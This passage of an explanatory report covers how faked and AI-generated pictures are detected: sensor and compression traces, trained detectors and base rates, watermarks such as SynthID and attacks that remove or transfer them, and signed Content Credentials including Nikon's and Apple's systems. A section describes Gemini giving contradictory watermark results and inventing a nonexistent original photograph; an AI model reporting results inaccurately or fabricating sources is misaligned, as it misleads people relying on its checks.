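where k is a tiny number that differs from pixel to pixel but stays the same in every picture the camera takes. To find the pattern, an examiner takes, say, 100 pictures from the camera, removes as much of the visible scene as possible from each, and averages what is left. Averaging 100 pictures shrinks the random noise to a tenth, while the pattern stays. If a disputed picture contains the same pattern, it probably came from that camera. If the pattern is missing from one patch, someone may have pasted that patch in.

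The method needs the camera, or many pictures known to come from it. A missing pattern is weaker evidence than a matching one, because someone with no intent to deceive can remove the pattern by shrinking a picture or smoothing away its noise.

Saving a file leaves traces too. The common JPEG format divides a picture into small square blocks, describes each one with a set of numbers, and rounds the numbers to save space. Suppose the first save rounds a number to a multiple of 3, and a later save rounds the result to a multiple of 2. The first save allows only 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on, which the second turns into 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and so on, if halves round up. The values 2 and 8 never appear, although they would be common in a file saved only once. These gaps show that the picture was saved twice. If part of the picture lacks them, that part may have come from another file. But social media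 sites routinely save uploaded pictures again, so a second save alone isn't evidence of forgery, and each further save makes earlier traces harder to read.

Evidence from lighting can survive this treatment. In a photograph taken in sunlight, an examiner can draw a line from the tip of each shadow through the tip of the object that cast it. All the lines should meet at the position of the sun, which may be outside the frame. American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* explains that lines joining points on an object to the same points in its reflection in a flat mirror should also meet at one place. Drawing these lines is much more reliable than judging shadows by eye, but the examiner needs several points that can be matched with confidence. Consistent lines don't prove that the picture is genuine, because a forger or a generator may have got the lighting right.

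### Detectors trained on generated pictures

Detectors are programs that judge from a picture itself whether someone altered or generated it. Developers build most current ones by training a neural network on many labeled real and generated pictures to separate the two groups, rather than by choosing a particular trace to look for. The network gives each new picture a score, and the program flags pictures that score above a threshold the developers set. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs.

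A network trained to tell real pictures from fakes can learn any difference between the two groups, including accidental ones. If all the real pictures in the training set came from a few cameras and all the fakes from a few generators, it may learn to recognise those sources and fail on pictures from other sources.

Developers often report very high accuracy in their own tests. Roca and colleagues report that Microsoft's detector was right more than 95% of the time for both real and generated pictures, far better than the players of their game. But Kamali and colleagues describe a comparison of four detection methods in which cropping and compression, both common on social media, reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. In another test, similar changes reduced accuracy only from 90% to 85%. The loss of accuracy evidently depends on the detector, so buyers need to know how a detector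 performs on the kind of file they will receive.

Detectors trained on GAN pictures tend to fail on pictures from diffusion models, because the two kinds of generator leave different patterns. Tan and colleagues cite research in which developers kept retraining a detector as new generators came out. Retraining helped it recognise pictures from later generators, but its accuracy still fell when the way generators worked changed greatly.

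Collections of test pictures also go out of date quickly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Real or Fake* that their new detector outperformed the others they tested. The generated pictures in their collection came from models that were established by 2024, such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the results are weak evidence about pictures from the current Google and OpenAI models.

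Asking a chatbot is easier than running a detector, but the 2026 results in the table suggest that chatbots are unreliable. The four models caught nearly all the fakes from one generator and almost none from another. A chatbot may even miss fakes made by its own company's generator. Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught only 7% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. In Tordjman's study, GPT-4o missed some of the X-rays it had generated itself, though it beat the Google and Meta models by a wide margin. A chatbot that can check for a hidden watermark doesn't have to rely on how the picture looks.

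### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. An insurer runs it on 10,000 pictures, 100 of which are fake.

- It flags 95 of the 100 fakes.
- It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real pictures, which is 495.
- Of the 590 alarms, 95 are right, or about 16%.

A customer whose picture sets off the alarm is therefore probably honest. The alarm is still useful evidence, because its likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5 = 19 raises the probability that the picture is fake from 1% to 16%. But fakes are so rare that an alarm alone isn't enough to accuse anyone.

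The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of pictures that are fake | Share of alarms that are right | Share of unflagged pictures that are fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |

Many laboratory tests use roughly equal numbers of real and fake pictures, as in the last row. A developer can therefore report honestly that 95% of a detector's alarms were right in testing, while an insurer who buys it can find that most of its alarms are wrong in use. If compression also reduced the share of fakes the detector caught from 95% to 60%, and false alarms stayed the same, only 11% of the insurer's alarms would be right.

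For 95% of its alarms to be right when 1% of pictures are fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real picture in 2,000. Confirming a rate that low requires testing many real photographs. The AI models in Tan's experiment flagged none of the 200 real photographs, but a program that wrongly flags 1.5% of real pictures would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. If that program also caught 44% of fakes, the models' average in the experiment, only 23% of the insurer's alarms would be right.

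A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two alarms with a ratio of 19 each would raise the probability that a picture is fake from 1% to 78%. But the mistakes of Tan's four models were strongly correlated, so a real photograph that one program flags as fake may well be flagged by the next. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', but a human check is much weaker evidence. In Tan's experiment, a person's verdict of "fake" had an average ratio of about 1.8, which would raise the insurer's estimate from 16% to 26%.

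The insurer would learn more by asking for the original file or sending someone to look at the car. An alarm is good enough for choosing which customers to ask, since a false alarm then takes an honest customer a few minutes. Automatically rejecting the flagged claims would wrong 495 honest customers to stop 95 dishonest ones. No detector of this kind would catch a genuine picture of somebody else's car.

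### Phones that edit every picture

The example assumes that every picture is either real or fake, but pictures from a modern phone are hard to classify that way. When someone takes a picture, the phone may record several frames, line them up and merge them. It then typically reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts the brightness of different areas. In portrait mode, software blurs the background to imitate a larger camera's lens. Some phones use neural networks for parts of this work, and the owner may never see an unprocessed version.

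Merging frames and smoothing noise make forensic work harder because they can weaken the sensor pattern. Li and colleagues warn that harmless processing can weaken camera traces, so their absence doesn't show that a picture is AI-generated. A detector may also react to neural processing in a photograph that nobody tried to falsify. Owners also edit their photographs, often with AI tools that brighten a face or change the colours.

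Li and colleagues therefore sort pictures into four groups instead of two:

- pictures straight from a camera
- pictures whose look AI has changed without meaning to change what they show
- pictures in which AI has added, removed or replaced something
- pictures generated entirely by AI

The program examines camera traces separately from the content of the scene. A portrait restyled by AI may have lost its camera traces but still show the same person, while a news photograph with one inserted object may keep its traces everywhere else. Some pictures have both kinds of change, because someone can insert an object and then smooth the whole picture. If a trusted earlier version exists, the program can also compare the two and show what changed, as World Press Photo's analysts do when they compare contest entries with the original files.

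Even a picture in the second group can mislead if the software invents an important detail. In the Puloka murder case, the prosecution's analyst objected to detail that AI enhancement had added to a bystander's video. A phone could add such detail without anyone choosing to enhance the picture. If a car is too far away for the sensor to record its number plate, and the software fills in plausible digits, the photograph is still good evidence that a car was there, but it isn't evidence of whose car it was.

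## Watermarks in generated images

Sensor patterns and misshapen hands are accidental traces, so phone software can erase the patterns and better models can avoid misshapen hands. A watermark is a signal that the company running an image generator deliberately hides in the pixels of every picture the generator makes. Matching software can look for that signal later.

A watermark has to be invisible and survive cropping and compression. The software that detects it must also almost never report a watermark in an unmarked picture. Usually the software has only the picture itself, without an unmarked copy for comparison or the user's prompt.

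### Two places to hide a signal

Some watermarks are added after the picture has been generated. Developers train two neural networks together, an encoder that slightly changes a picture's pixels and a decoder that tells changed pictures from unchanged ones. During training, they crop, blur, rotate or compress the changed picture before passing it to the decoder, so the encoder learns to make changes that survive such edits. They also limit how different the marked picture may look from the original. The watermark can carry a payload, a string of bits (ones and zeros) that might identify the company or the model.

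Other watermarks go into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, describe how this works in a version of Stable Diffusion whose starting noise is a list of 16,384 random numbers, about half of them positive and half negative:

1. The company uses a secret key to choose which numbers are positive, in a way that still looks random to everyone else.
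2. The generator turns this noise into a picture as usual.
3. To check a picture later, software runs the generator backwards and estimates the noise it started from.
4. The software tests whether the positive and negative signs fit the key.

The estimate is never exact, and compressing or resizing the picture makes it worse, but the test can still work when many of the signs are wrong. Some early versions reused one pattern in every picture, so outsiders could work out the pattern from a large enough collection. Newer versions choose new signs for each picture.

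A watermark in the noise can leave image quality unchanged, because the watermarked noise looks like any other noise. But it depends on the design of a particular generator, so a company with several models may need several detectors. A watermark added to the finished pixels works with any generator but slightly changes the picture. A fainter mark is harder to see but easier to lose, and a longer payload is harder to hide.

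### Telling a watermark from luck

Suppose a company hides the same 48 bits in all its pictures. Its software reads 48 bits from a suspect picture and counts how many match. If the picture carries no watermark, each bit has an even chance of matching, so about 24 will match by luck.

The company decides to report a watermark when at least 41 bits match, which means that no more than seven are wrong. Writing C(48, k) for the number of ways to choose which k bits are wrong, the number of results that pass is

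C(48, 0) + C(48, 1) + … + C(48, 7) = 87,825,941

There are 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, equally likely results in all, so the chance that an unmarked picture passes is

87,825,941 ÷ 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. Accepting 36 matches would catch more pictures whose watermark had suffered damage, but it would raise the chance of a false match to about 1 in 2,800.

That difference matters when many people use the software. Google's search engine, chatbot and browser handle more than a million requests a day to check files (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). If none of those files carried a watermark, the stricter rule would falsely match about one file every three days, and the looser rule about 360 a day.

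Real bits don't behave quite like fair coins. A decoder might tend to read a certain bit as a one, for example, and the true error rate could then be higher than the calculated one. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, recommend measuring the rate instead. They score a large set of pictures known to be unmarked and see where the suspect picture falls among them:

p = (1 + unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + all unmarked pictures tested)

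If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the suspect one, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%. This needs no theory about coins, but the test pictures have to resemble the ones people will submit. The company would also have to score more than 3 million unmarked pictures to support a figure of 3 in 10 million.

### How well SynthID survives everyday changes

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced its SynthID watermark in August 2023. Google adds it to the pixels of finished images, mainly so that it can use one watermark for all its present and future models. Constantin reports that Google had put SynthID on more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026.

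Gowal and colleagues, who built SynthID, judged the watermark's visibility mostly by asking people. Team members compared marked and unmarked copies of an image side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The goal was for them to do little better than guess. Outside raters then looked for flaws in 1,000 generated pictures, with and without watermarks. SynthID-O, the version Google supplies to partners, added fewer visible flaws than any of its rivals.

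The team also watermarked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 everyday changes such as cropping, filters and compression, and then tried to detect the watermarks. They set each system to report a false match in about 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

| System | Found after changes of random strength | Found after the harshest changes | Found after the harshest combinations of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
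| SynthID-O (Google) | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% |
| WAM (Meta) | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 70% | 60% | 7% |

The last column is probably the most relevant to social media, where a picture may go through a screenshot, a crop and several rounds of compression. SynthID-O has a very large lead in that column, but its own developer ran the test. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, a million unmarked pictures would produce about 1,000 false matches. A public checker presumably needs a stricter setting, which would find somewhat fewer watermarks.

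Reading a watermark's payload is harder than detecting the watermark. SynthID-O hides 136 bits, and after changes of random strength to the image, the software read 99.59% of them correctly. If errors in each bit were independent, it would read all 136 correctly only about 57% of the time. A company that wants the payload to identify a particular customer therefore has to repeat the information or add an error-correcting code.

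Some pictures are also hard to mark because they have little detail to hide a signal in. Gowal and colleagues had trouble with logos, sparse drawings and pictures with few colours, and suggest leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked. They don't discuss forged paperwork, but a receipt on a plain white background has some of the same features.

### Public checking tools

OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark on 19 May 2026 for pictures made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers. It had been attaching Content Credentials, signed records of where a file came from, since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company wanted both because a signed record can hold much more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot or an upload, either of which can strip the record away.

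The same day, OpenAI opened a web page where anyone could upload a picture and check it for either signal. The page now also accepts audio files and PDFs. The tool can help show how a picture was made, but OpenAI warns that a positive result doesn't confirm that the picture is accurate, unedited or shown in the right context.

In November 2025, Google began letting people check images for SynthID by asking its Gemini chatbot (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). On 7 October 2026, it opened a separate website that recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google has promised to add Apple.

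### The senator in the hospital bed

In July 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, in a hospital bed, in great distress and covered in tubes. He had largely disappeared from public view after going to hospital following an emergency call on 14 June. The fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The watermark had survived screenshots and reposting.

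Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, used OpenAI's checking page to determine that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, although its watermark was Google's technology. He also noticed tubes that ran into one another and connected to nothing, and found no credible news outlet that had reported the scene.

This other evidence was useful because a watermark could also have come from someone editing a real hospital photograph. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its articles about fake images, but advises readers not to rely on it alone.

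### When a chatbot reports the result

A detector can work correctly and still mislead people if a chatbot misreports its result. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini gave different answers when reporters asked it to check the picture for SynthID. Gemini first answered that the picture contained signs of Google's AI. Later that day it answered that the picture was an authentic photograph, without mentioning SynthID. Less than an hour after that, it answered that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

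Google couldn't explain why the answers about the watermark differed, and nobody outside the company could tell which was right. The reporters had better evidence than the watermark. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene less than an hour before the White House did, and in her version Levy Armstrong looked composed.

In July, Lead Stories (2026), another fact-checking site, found a repeatable fault in Gemini's watermark detection. When its staff checked two files in one chat, the first result could affect the second. For example, after checking an image without a watermark, Gemini missed the watermark in a video. The staff suspected that the fault arose because the detector is built into a chatbot rather than offered as a separate tool, as OpenAI's is.

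Chatbots also add details that no watermark could supply. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) gave Gemini a generated picture of Donald Trump on a golf course with the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly said that the picture was AI-generated or edited, but then claimed that the original, without Grimace, showed the two men at a Florida golf club in March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph.

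### What finding a watermark proves, and what missing one doesn't

Take the insurer with 10,000 pictures, 100 of them fake. Suppose 30 of the fakes carry a watermark that its software can find, and the software also reports one in 0.1% of the real pictures (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio for a watermark is

30% ÷ 0.1% = 300

This raises the probability that a picture is fake from 1% to about 75%. An alarm from the ordinary detector in the earlier example raised it only to 16%.

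If the software finds nothing, the ratio is 70 ÷ 99.9, or about 0.7, and the probability falls from 1% to 0.7%. This assumes that forgers don't expect a check. If they do, they can choose a generator without a watermark. When only two fakes in 100 carry a mark, the ratio for a missing mark is 0.98, so a missing mark is almost no evidence that the image is real.

After the fake of McConnell had spread, his office released a photograph of him, and people suspected that it was AI-generated too. The absence of a watermark could not have proved that the photograph was real. PolitiFact looked at other evidence, including whether the cropped copy on his website matched the larger picture.

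The ratio of 300 also depends on what counts as fake. Google's website reports that a file "was made or edited" with AI, without distinguishing the two. A customer who brightens a genuine photograph of a dented car with a Google or OpenAI tool may therefore send in a picture with a watermark. If 2% of honest customers did this, the insurer would find watermarks in about 2.1% of real pictures, and the ratio would drop to

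30% ÷ 2.1% ≈ 14

A watermark would then raise the probability that a picture is fake to only about 13%. It would still be excellent evidence that someone had used AI on the picture, but weak evidence of fraud. As people use AI for more routine editing, watermarks will become less useful for spotting forgeries, even if the detectors are perfectly accurate.

Two weeks after Google's website opened, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong. But the denials aren't conclusive, since a politician may not know which software an assistant used to tidy up a picture.

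### Generators outside the scheme

When Novak uploaded a picture made with xAI's Grok, Google's website found no SynthID watermark and reported that it was "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner". This was correct, since SynthID didn't cover Grok, and the website added that the picture might come from another company's tool. Novak worries that many people will see that there is no watermark and assume the picture is real.

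Some laws now require companies to mark generated pictures, but The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that many makers of image generators have little incentive to join a shared scheme. A careful forger can easily avoid a watermark, because anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer can choose not to add one.

Even watermarked pictures can go undetected, because each detector recognises only certain marks. Google's website checks only for SynthID, and OpenAI's page only for signals from OpenAI's own tools. Meta has a separate checker for its own pictures. Checking for all the marks would require using every company's checker, which would increase the chance of a false match. If five independent checkers each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, about 0.5% of those pictures would set off at least one.

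### Removing a watermark

A watermark can disappear even when no one is trying to remove it. Constantin cites a July 2026 Reuters investigation in which Meta's checker failed to identify some of Meta's own generated pictures after they were cropped.

Deliberate removal is a harder problem for developers. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without clearly spoiling the result. They prove that no watermark can be strong if two assumptions hold:

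- The attacker can judge whether a changed version is still a good response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good response.

The result makes sense because a watermark with few false matches can match only a small fraction of all good pictures. Most good alternatives to a marked picture are therefore unmarked, and an attacker who can move freely among the alternatives will eventually reach an unmarked one. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack on several text and image watermarks, and it removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions behind the result to become easier to meet as AI models improve.

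The theorem doesn't prove that removing a watermark takes few resources, or that the attacker ends up with the same picture. A changed picture hardly matters in a hoax about a sick senator, because many different images of the senator in a hospital bed would work equally well. Someone forging a receipt has fewer alternatives, because the date and total must stay exactly right.

Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make attacks on SynthID too expensive to carry out in large numbers. Wang and colleagues are less hopeful about watermarks added to the pixels of finished images, writing that other generative models can easily remove a mark faint enough to be invisible. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warns journalists that people have built tools that they say remove SynthID. If those tools work and are free, removal adds little to the cost of a forgery.

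### Watermarks on real photographs

A forger can remove the watermark from a generated image so that it might pass as real, or add one to a real photograph so that it looks fake. In a powerful form of the liar's dividend, a politician caught on camera could use an added watermark to dismiss the photograph, citing a watermark detector's result as evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested this attack on watermarks hidden in the starting noise. A forger with only one watermarked picture and no secret key could transfer the mark to a real photograph or a new generated picture. SemBind, an earlier defence, ties the watermark to what the picture shows, so the mark should fail if someone moves it to another picture. In the new tests, SemBind still accepted up to 55% of the real photographs with a transferred mark and up to 46% of the new generated pictures.

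Separate programs that look for suspicious watermarks did no better. One flagged about a fifth to a quarter of the new pictures with a transferred mark, but it also flagged at least 96.8% of blurred pictures with genuine watermarks. Another raised few false alarms but missed nearly four-fifths of the forgeries.

Wang and colleagues propose a system called Tripwire-WM, which first drafts a picture and reduces the draft's content to a short code. It then generates the final picture from a set of starting numbers whose signs carry the watermark and whose sizes carry the code. To check a picture later, the software compares the code with what the picture shows. If the watermark is valid but the code doesn't match the picture, that is evidence of forgery, and the software alerts the company.

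In the same tests, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the real photographs with a transferred mark and at most 1.8% of the new pictures. It still accepted at least 99% of genuine watermarked pictures when set to allow one false match in a million.

The system generates every picture twice, which roughly doubles the computing. If a genuine picture has been heavily processed, the software may detect the watermark but fail to read the code, so it can't confirm where the picture came from. The defence also depends on the secrecy of the network that writes the codes, and there is no mathematical proof that forgers can't work around it. It applies only to watermarks in the starting noise, so Google could not simply add it to SynthID.

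Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID's encoder to fit each watermark to its picture, which should make the mark harder to transfer to another picture. They also suggest storing a compact description of every generated picture and accepting a watermark only if the picture matches a stored description. A real photograph with a transferred mark would then fail this check. But storage costs money, and the more descriptions a company keeps, the more often an unrelated picture will match one by accident. If the company deletes old descriptions to limit this, it can no longer confirm that it generated the older pictures.

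Public checkers make all of these defences harder to maintain, because a forger can use one to test whether an attempt has worked. Tripwire-WM's results assume that forgers can't use the detector at all. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google bars bulk queries to its website. OpenAI, by contrast, has let developers build its checks into their own software since July. Wang and colleagues envisage a trusted service that would check pictures for fact-checkers, platforms and regulators. Members of the public who doubted a picture would have to persuade one of these groups to have it checked.

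## Content Credentials and cameras that sign their photographs

A watermark can help expose a generated picture, but it doesn't help a photographer whose genuine picture people refuse to believe. Mitch McConnell's office had that problem after the fake hospital picture spread. A camera can help by attaching a signed record to each photograph, so that anyone can later check where the file came from and whether somebody changed it. This resembles the tamper-proof log that Laas proposed.

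The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Amazon, Meta and Sony. The C2PA calls the records Content Credentials, and people first hoped these would help unmask fakes. Kodera (小寺, 2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, from a broadcasters' meeting in Tokyo, that generated pictures now look so good that the task has become signing what is genuine.

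### What a signed record contains

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, covers how to store the records and how to decide which ones to trust. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that follows it. The camera builds the record in five steps:

1. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that works as a digital fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With a common method called SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.
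2. It writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time and the fact that the image came from a sensor.
3. It hashes each statement too, and lists all the hashes in a summary called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside organisation confirms who holds the key.

The signature relies on a pair of keys, one secret and one public, where the public key undoes what the secret one did. An old method called RSA can be shown with tiny numbers. Suppose the secret key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides use remainders after dividing by 33. If the claim's hash is 5, the camera computes 5⁷ = 78,125, and the remainder, 14, is the signature. Anyone can then compute 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, matching the hash. If someone alters the record and its hash becomes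 6, the old signature still gives 5, and the check fails. Anybody could work out the secret key from numbers this small, so real keys are enormous. Many signers also use a different kind of arithmetic.

A forger can also generate their own pair of keys, write a certificate that names a famous camera company, and sign a fake. The signature would pass the mathematical check, so checking software needs a trust list of the organisations whose certificates it accepts, and it should report any other signer as unknown. People decide who belongs on that list and can remove members who break the rules, so the system still depends on the kind of practice that Habgood-Coote described.

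### From the camera to the reader

The photographer sends the flood picture to a newspaper, where an editor crops and brightens it. Either change produces a file that no longer matches the camera's hash. The editing program therefore writes a second record, which lists both changes and includes the camera's record as the history of an "ingredient". The program signs the whole record with its own key. The newspaper can add a third record when it publishes the picture.

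A reader's software starts with the newest record and works backwards. Each check it makes answers a narrow question.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed this record, and nobody has changed it since | Somebody may have stolen or misused the key |
| Certificate and trust list | An accepted organisation issued the certificate | The camera that uses it may have a flaw |
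| Time-stamp | The record existed by that time | The scene may be older |
| Revocation | Nobody has cancelled the certificate | The flaw may not have come to light yet |
| Hashes of the statements | These are the statements that the signer signed | The statements may be false |
| Records of earlier versions | The history is the one the signer attached | A program may have left out an edit |
| Hash of the picture | The record belongs to this exact file | The picture may still mislead |

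The sixth row leaves out a weakness. Newspapers rarely publish the original camera file, so a reader can't compute its hash and compare it with the camera's record. The reader has to trust the editing program's record of what it opened and changed. A program that someone had tampered with could sign a record that lists a small adjustment when it had removed a person. Apple criticizes the whole approach for this reason and considers it vulnerable at every point in the editing chain. The newspaper, however, can keep the camera's file and compare it with the published photograph.

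The chain is also easy to break by accident. Magnet Forensics' *C2PA and media authentication* warns that if a file passes through one program that doesn't support the standard, nobody can repair the chain. This is true of that copy, but a newsroom that still has the original can start again from it.

Broadcasters have the most programs to worry about. Kodera reports that signed still photographs are beginning to reach them in useful numbers, and that in 2025 Sony released the first camcorder to support the standard. Adobe Premiere can handle the records, but specialised programs for editing news generally can't, and stations would also have to upgrade their archives, video servers and encoders. If pictures go through five systems that each keep the record 90% of the time (an invented figure), only 0.9⁵, or 59%, reach the audience with their records. Kodera recommends that newsrooms measure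 this survival rate themselves.

### Signing inside the camera

Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) also lists Sony, Nikon and Google's Pixel 10 phones as supporting the standard. Google's editing software can add to a photograph's credentials later, so a Pixel owner can both take and edit a photograph with tools that support the standard.

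Sony's checking service, Camera Verify, tests whether a camera photographed a three-dimensional scene or a screen, which a signature alone can't establish. The camera records depth as well as the picture, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. The depth data should show objects at many distances if the photograph is of a street, but a flat surface if it is of a screen. When the article appeared, the service was still a trial version and covered only still images from certain cameras.

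Signing a photograph in the camera is better than signing it on a computer afterwards, because it leaves less time for tampering. But a camera's sensor produces raw numbers that software has to turn into a viewable picture, and according to Apple, earlier systems signed only at the end of that process. An attacker who feeds false data into the connection behind the sensor, or takes control of the camera's operating system, can therefore get a valid signature on a false picture.

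### The Nikon failure

Nikon was the first camera maker to join C2PA, in 2021. It added signing to its Z6III camera with a software update on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). In early September a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed how to bypass the authenticity check with the camera's multiple exposure function, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. A camera that signs whatever this function produces can sign an image of a scene that was never in front of its lens.

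Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it emailed registered users to say it was cancelling the certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the cancellation covered every certificate issued since the launch, so photographers, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong, could no longer use the attached records as proof of origin.

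Cancelling the certificates didn't fully work either, because software detects a cancelled certificate only if it looks up whether the certificate is still valid. Some websites kept accepting Horshack's falsified images after the cancellation, according to heise online's *Photo news*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes the same point in its headline. The software company SoftwareSeni reports in a blog post, *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, that the service was still suspended in early 2026.

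The signed statement was false, even though the signature was valid and nobody had broken the cryptography. This kind of failure is more dangerous than a detector's mistake, because people expect detectors to be wrong sometimes but may treat a valid signature as proof. It also became known only because Horshack looked for it and published what he found, and a forger who had found it first would have kept it secret.

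### Apple Reference Image

Apple announced its own system, Apple Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. It doesn't rely on an editing history. Instead, it preserves a separate picture of what the sensor recorded, which people can compare with any later version. The design paper from Apple (2026) and an analysis by Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describe how it works:

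1. The photographer chooses Reference mode. The sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from changing any pixels.
2. The sensor signs the raw data immediately, before the phone's operating system receives it. Each sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it.
3. A security chip in the phone signs details that the sensor can't know, such as the focal length and the digital zoom.
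4. The phone adds two time-stamps from Apple and stores everything as a "digital negative".
5. If the photographer later chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. They check the signatures and turn the raw data into a viewable picture, with as little processing as possible.
6. Apple signs the result, and nobody can alter it afterwards without invalidating the signature.

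The photographer gets an ordinary photograph, which they can edit freely, and the reference image. If someone removes a bystander from the photograph, the bystander is still visible in the reference image. Apple's system deliberately creates the equivalent of the untouched prints that David King had to search for. The reference image also helps identify detail invented by a phone's software. If the ordinary photograph shows a sharp number plate and the reference image shows a blur, the digits came from the software.

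The two time-stamps set limits on when the photographer took the picture. The phone requests a new stamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and keeps the latest one, then requests another after the exposure. If the last stamp before a picture came at 14:00 and the next at 14:10, the photographer must have taken it in those ten minutes. The method still works without a signal, but the limits are wider. If the phone loses its connection at 14:00 and reconnects at 20:00, the photograph could come from any time in those six hours. Time-stamps like these would have shown which of Fenton's cannonball pictures came first, provided he took them far enough apart.

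Apple also uses an AI model, whose workings it keeps secret, to score whether the raw data looks like the output of a real Apple sensor. If pictures from one camera differ too much from what is expected, Apple can revoke all of that sensor's reference images. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai 2026) quotes the design paper as saying that Apple can also revoke a single photograph. If Nikon had been able to revoke only the false pictures, its honest customers would have kept the proof that their photographs were authentic.

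Gregory calls the method the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. But few photographs will qualify. Only the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max can take a reference image, and the cheaper model starts at $1,199. The photographer has to select the mode beforehand, because nobody can authenticate an ordinary photograph later. According to Apple's launch announcement (2026), the feature would not be available in China at first because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, people could develop and view reference images at launch but not take them.

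Apple's system doesn't use the C2PA standard. Apple lets other developers' apps display reference images on its phones, tablets and computers, but PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned before the launch that Apple's system might not work with other companies' systems. A picture desk that receives photographs from both iPhones and Sony cameras will need two ways of checking them.

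### Records that platforms lose or ignore

According to SoftwareSeni, social media services often remove a picture's attached data when they compress an upload, even if the service officially supports Content Credentials, so readers may not see the record. LinkedIn shows an icon that readers can click for a summary of the record.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated material. In its first audit, it published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. For the second, in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but even they labelled only some of the posts.

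Some of these failures happened because companies use different parts of an image file to record that it is AI-generated. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news organisations, examined the March results. OpenAI and Google's Gemini put this information in a C2PA record, whereas Meta's AI tool puts it in an older kind of photo data. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of the Meta pictures. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them, evidently because they don't check that part of the file.

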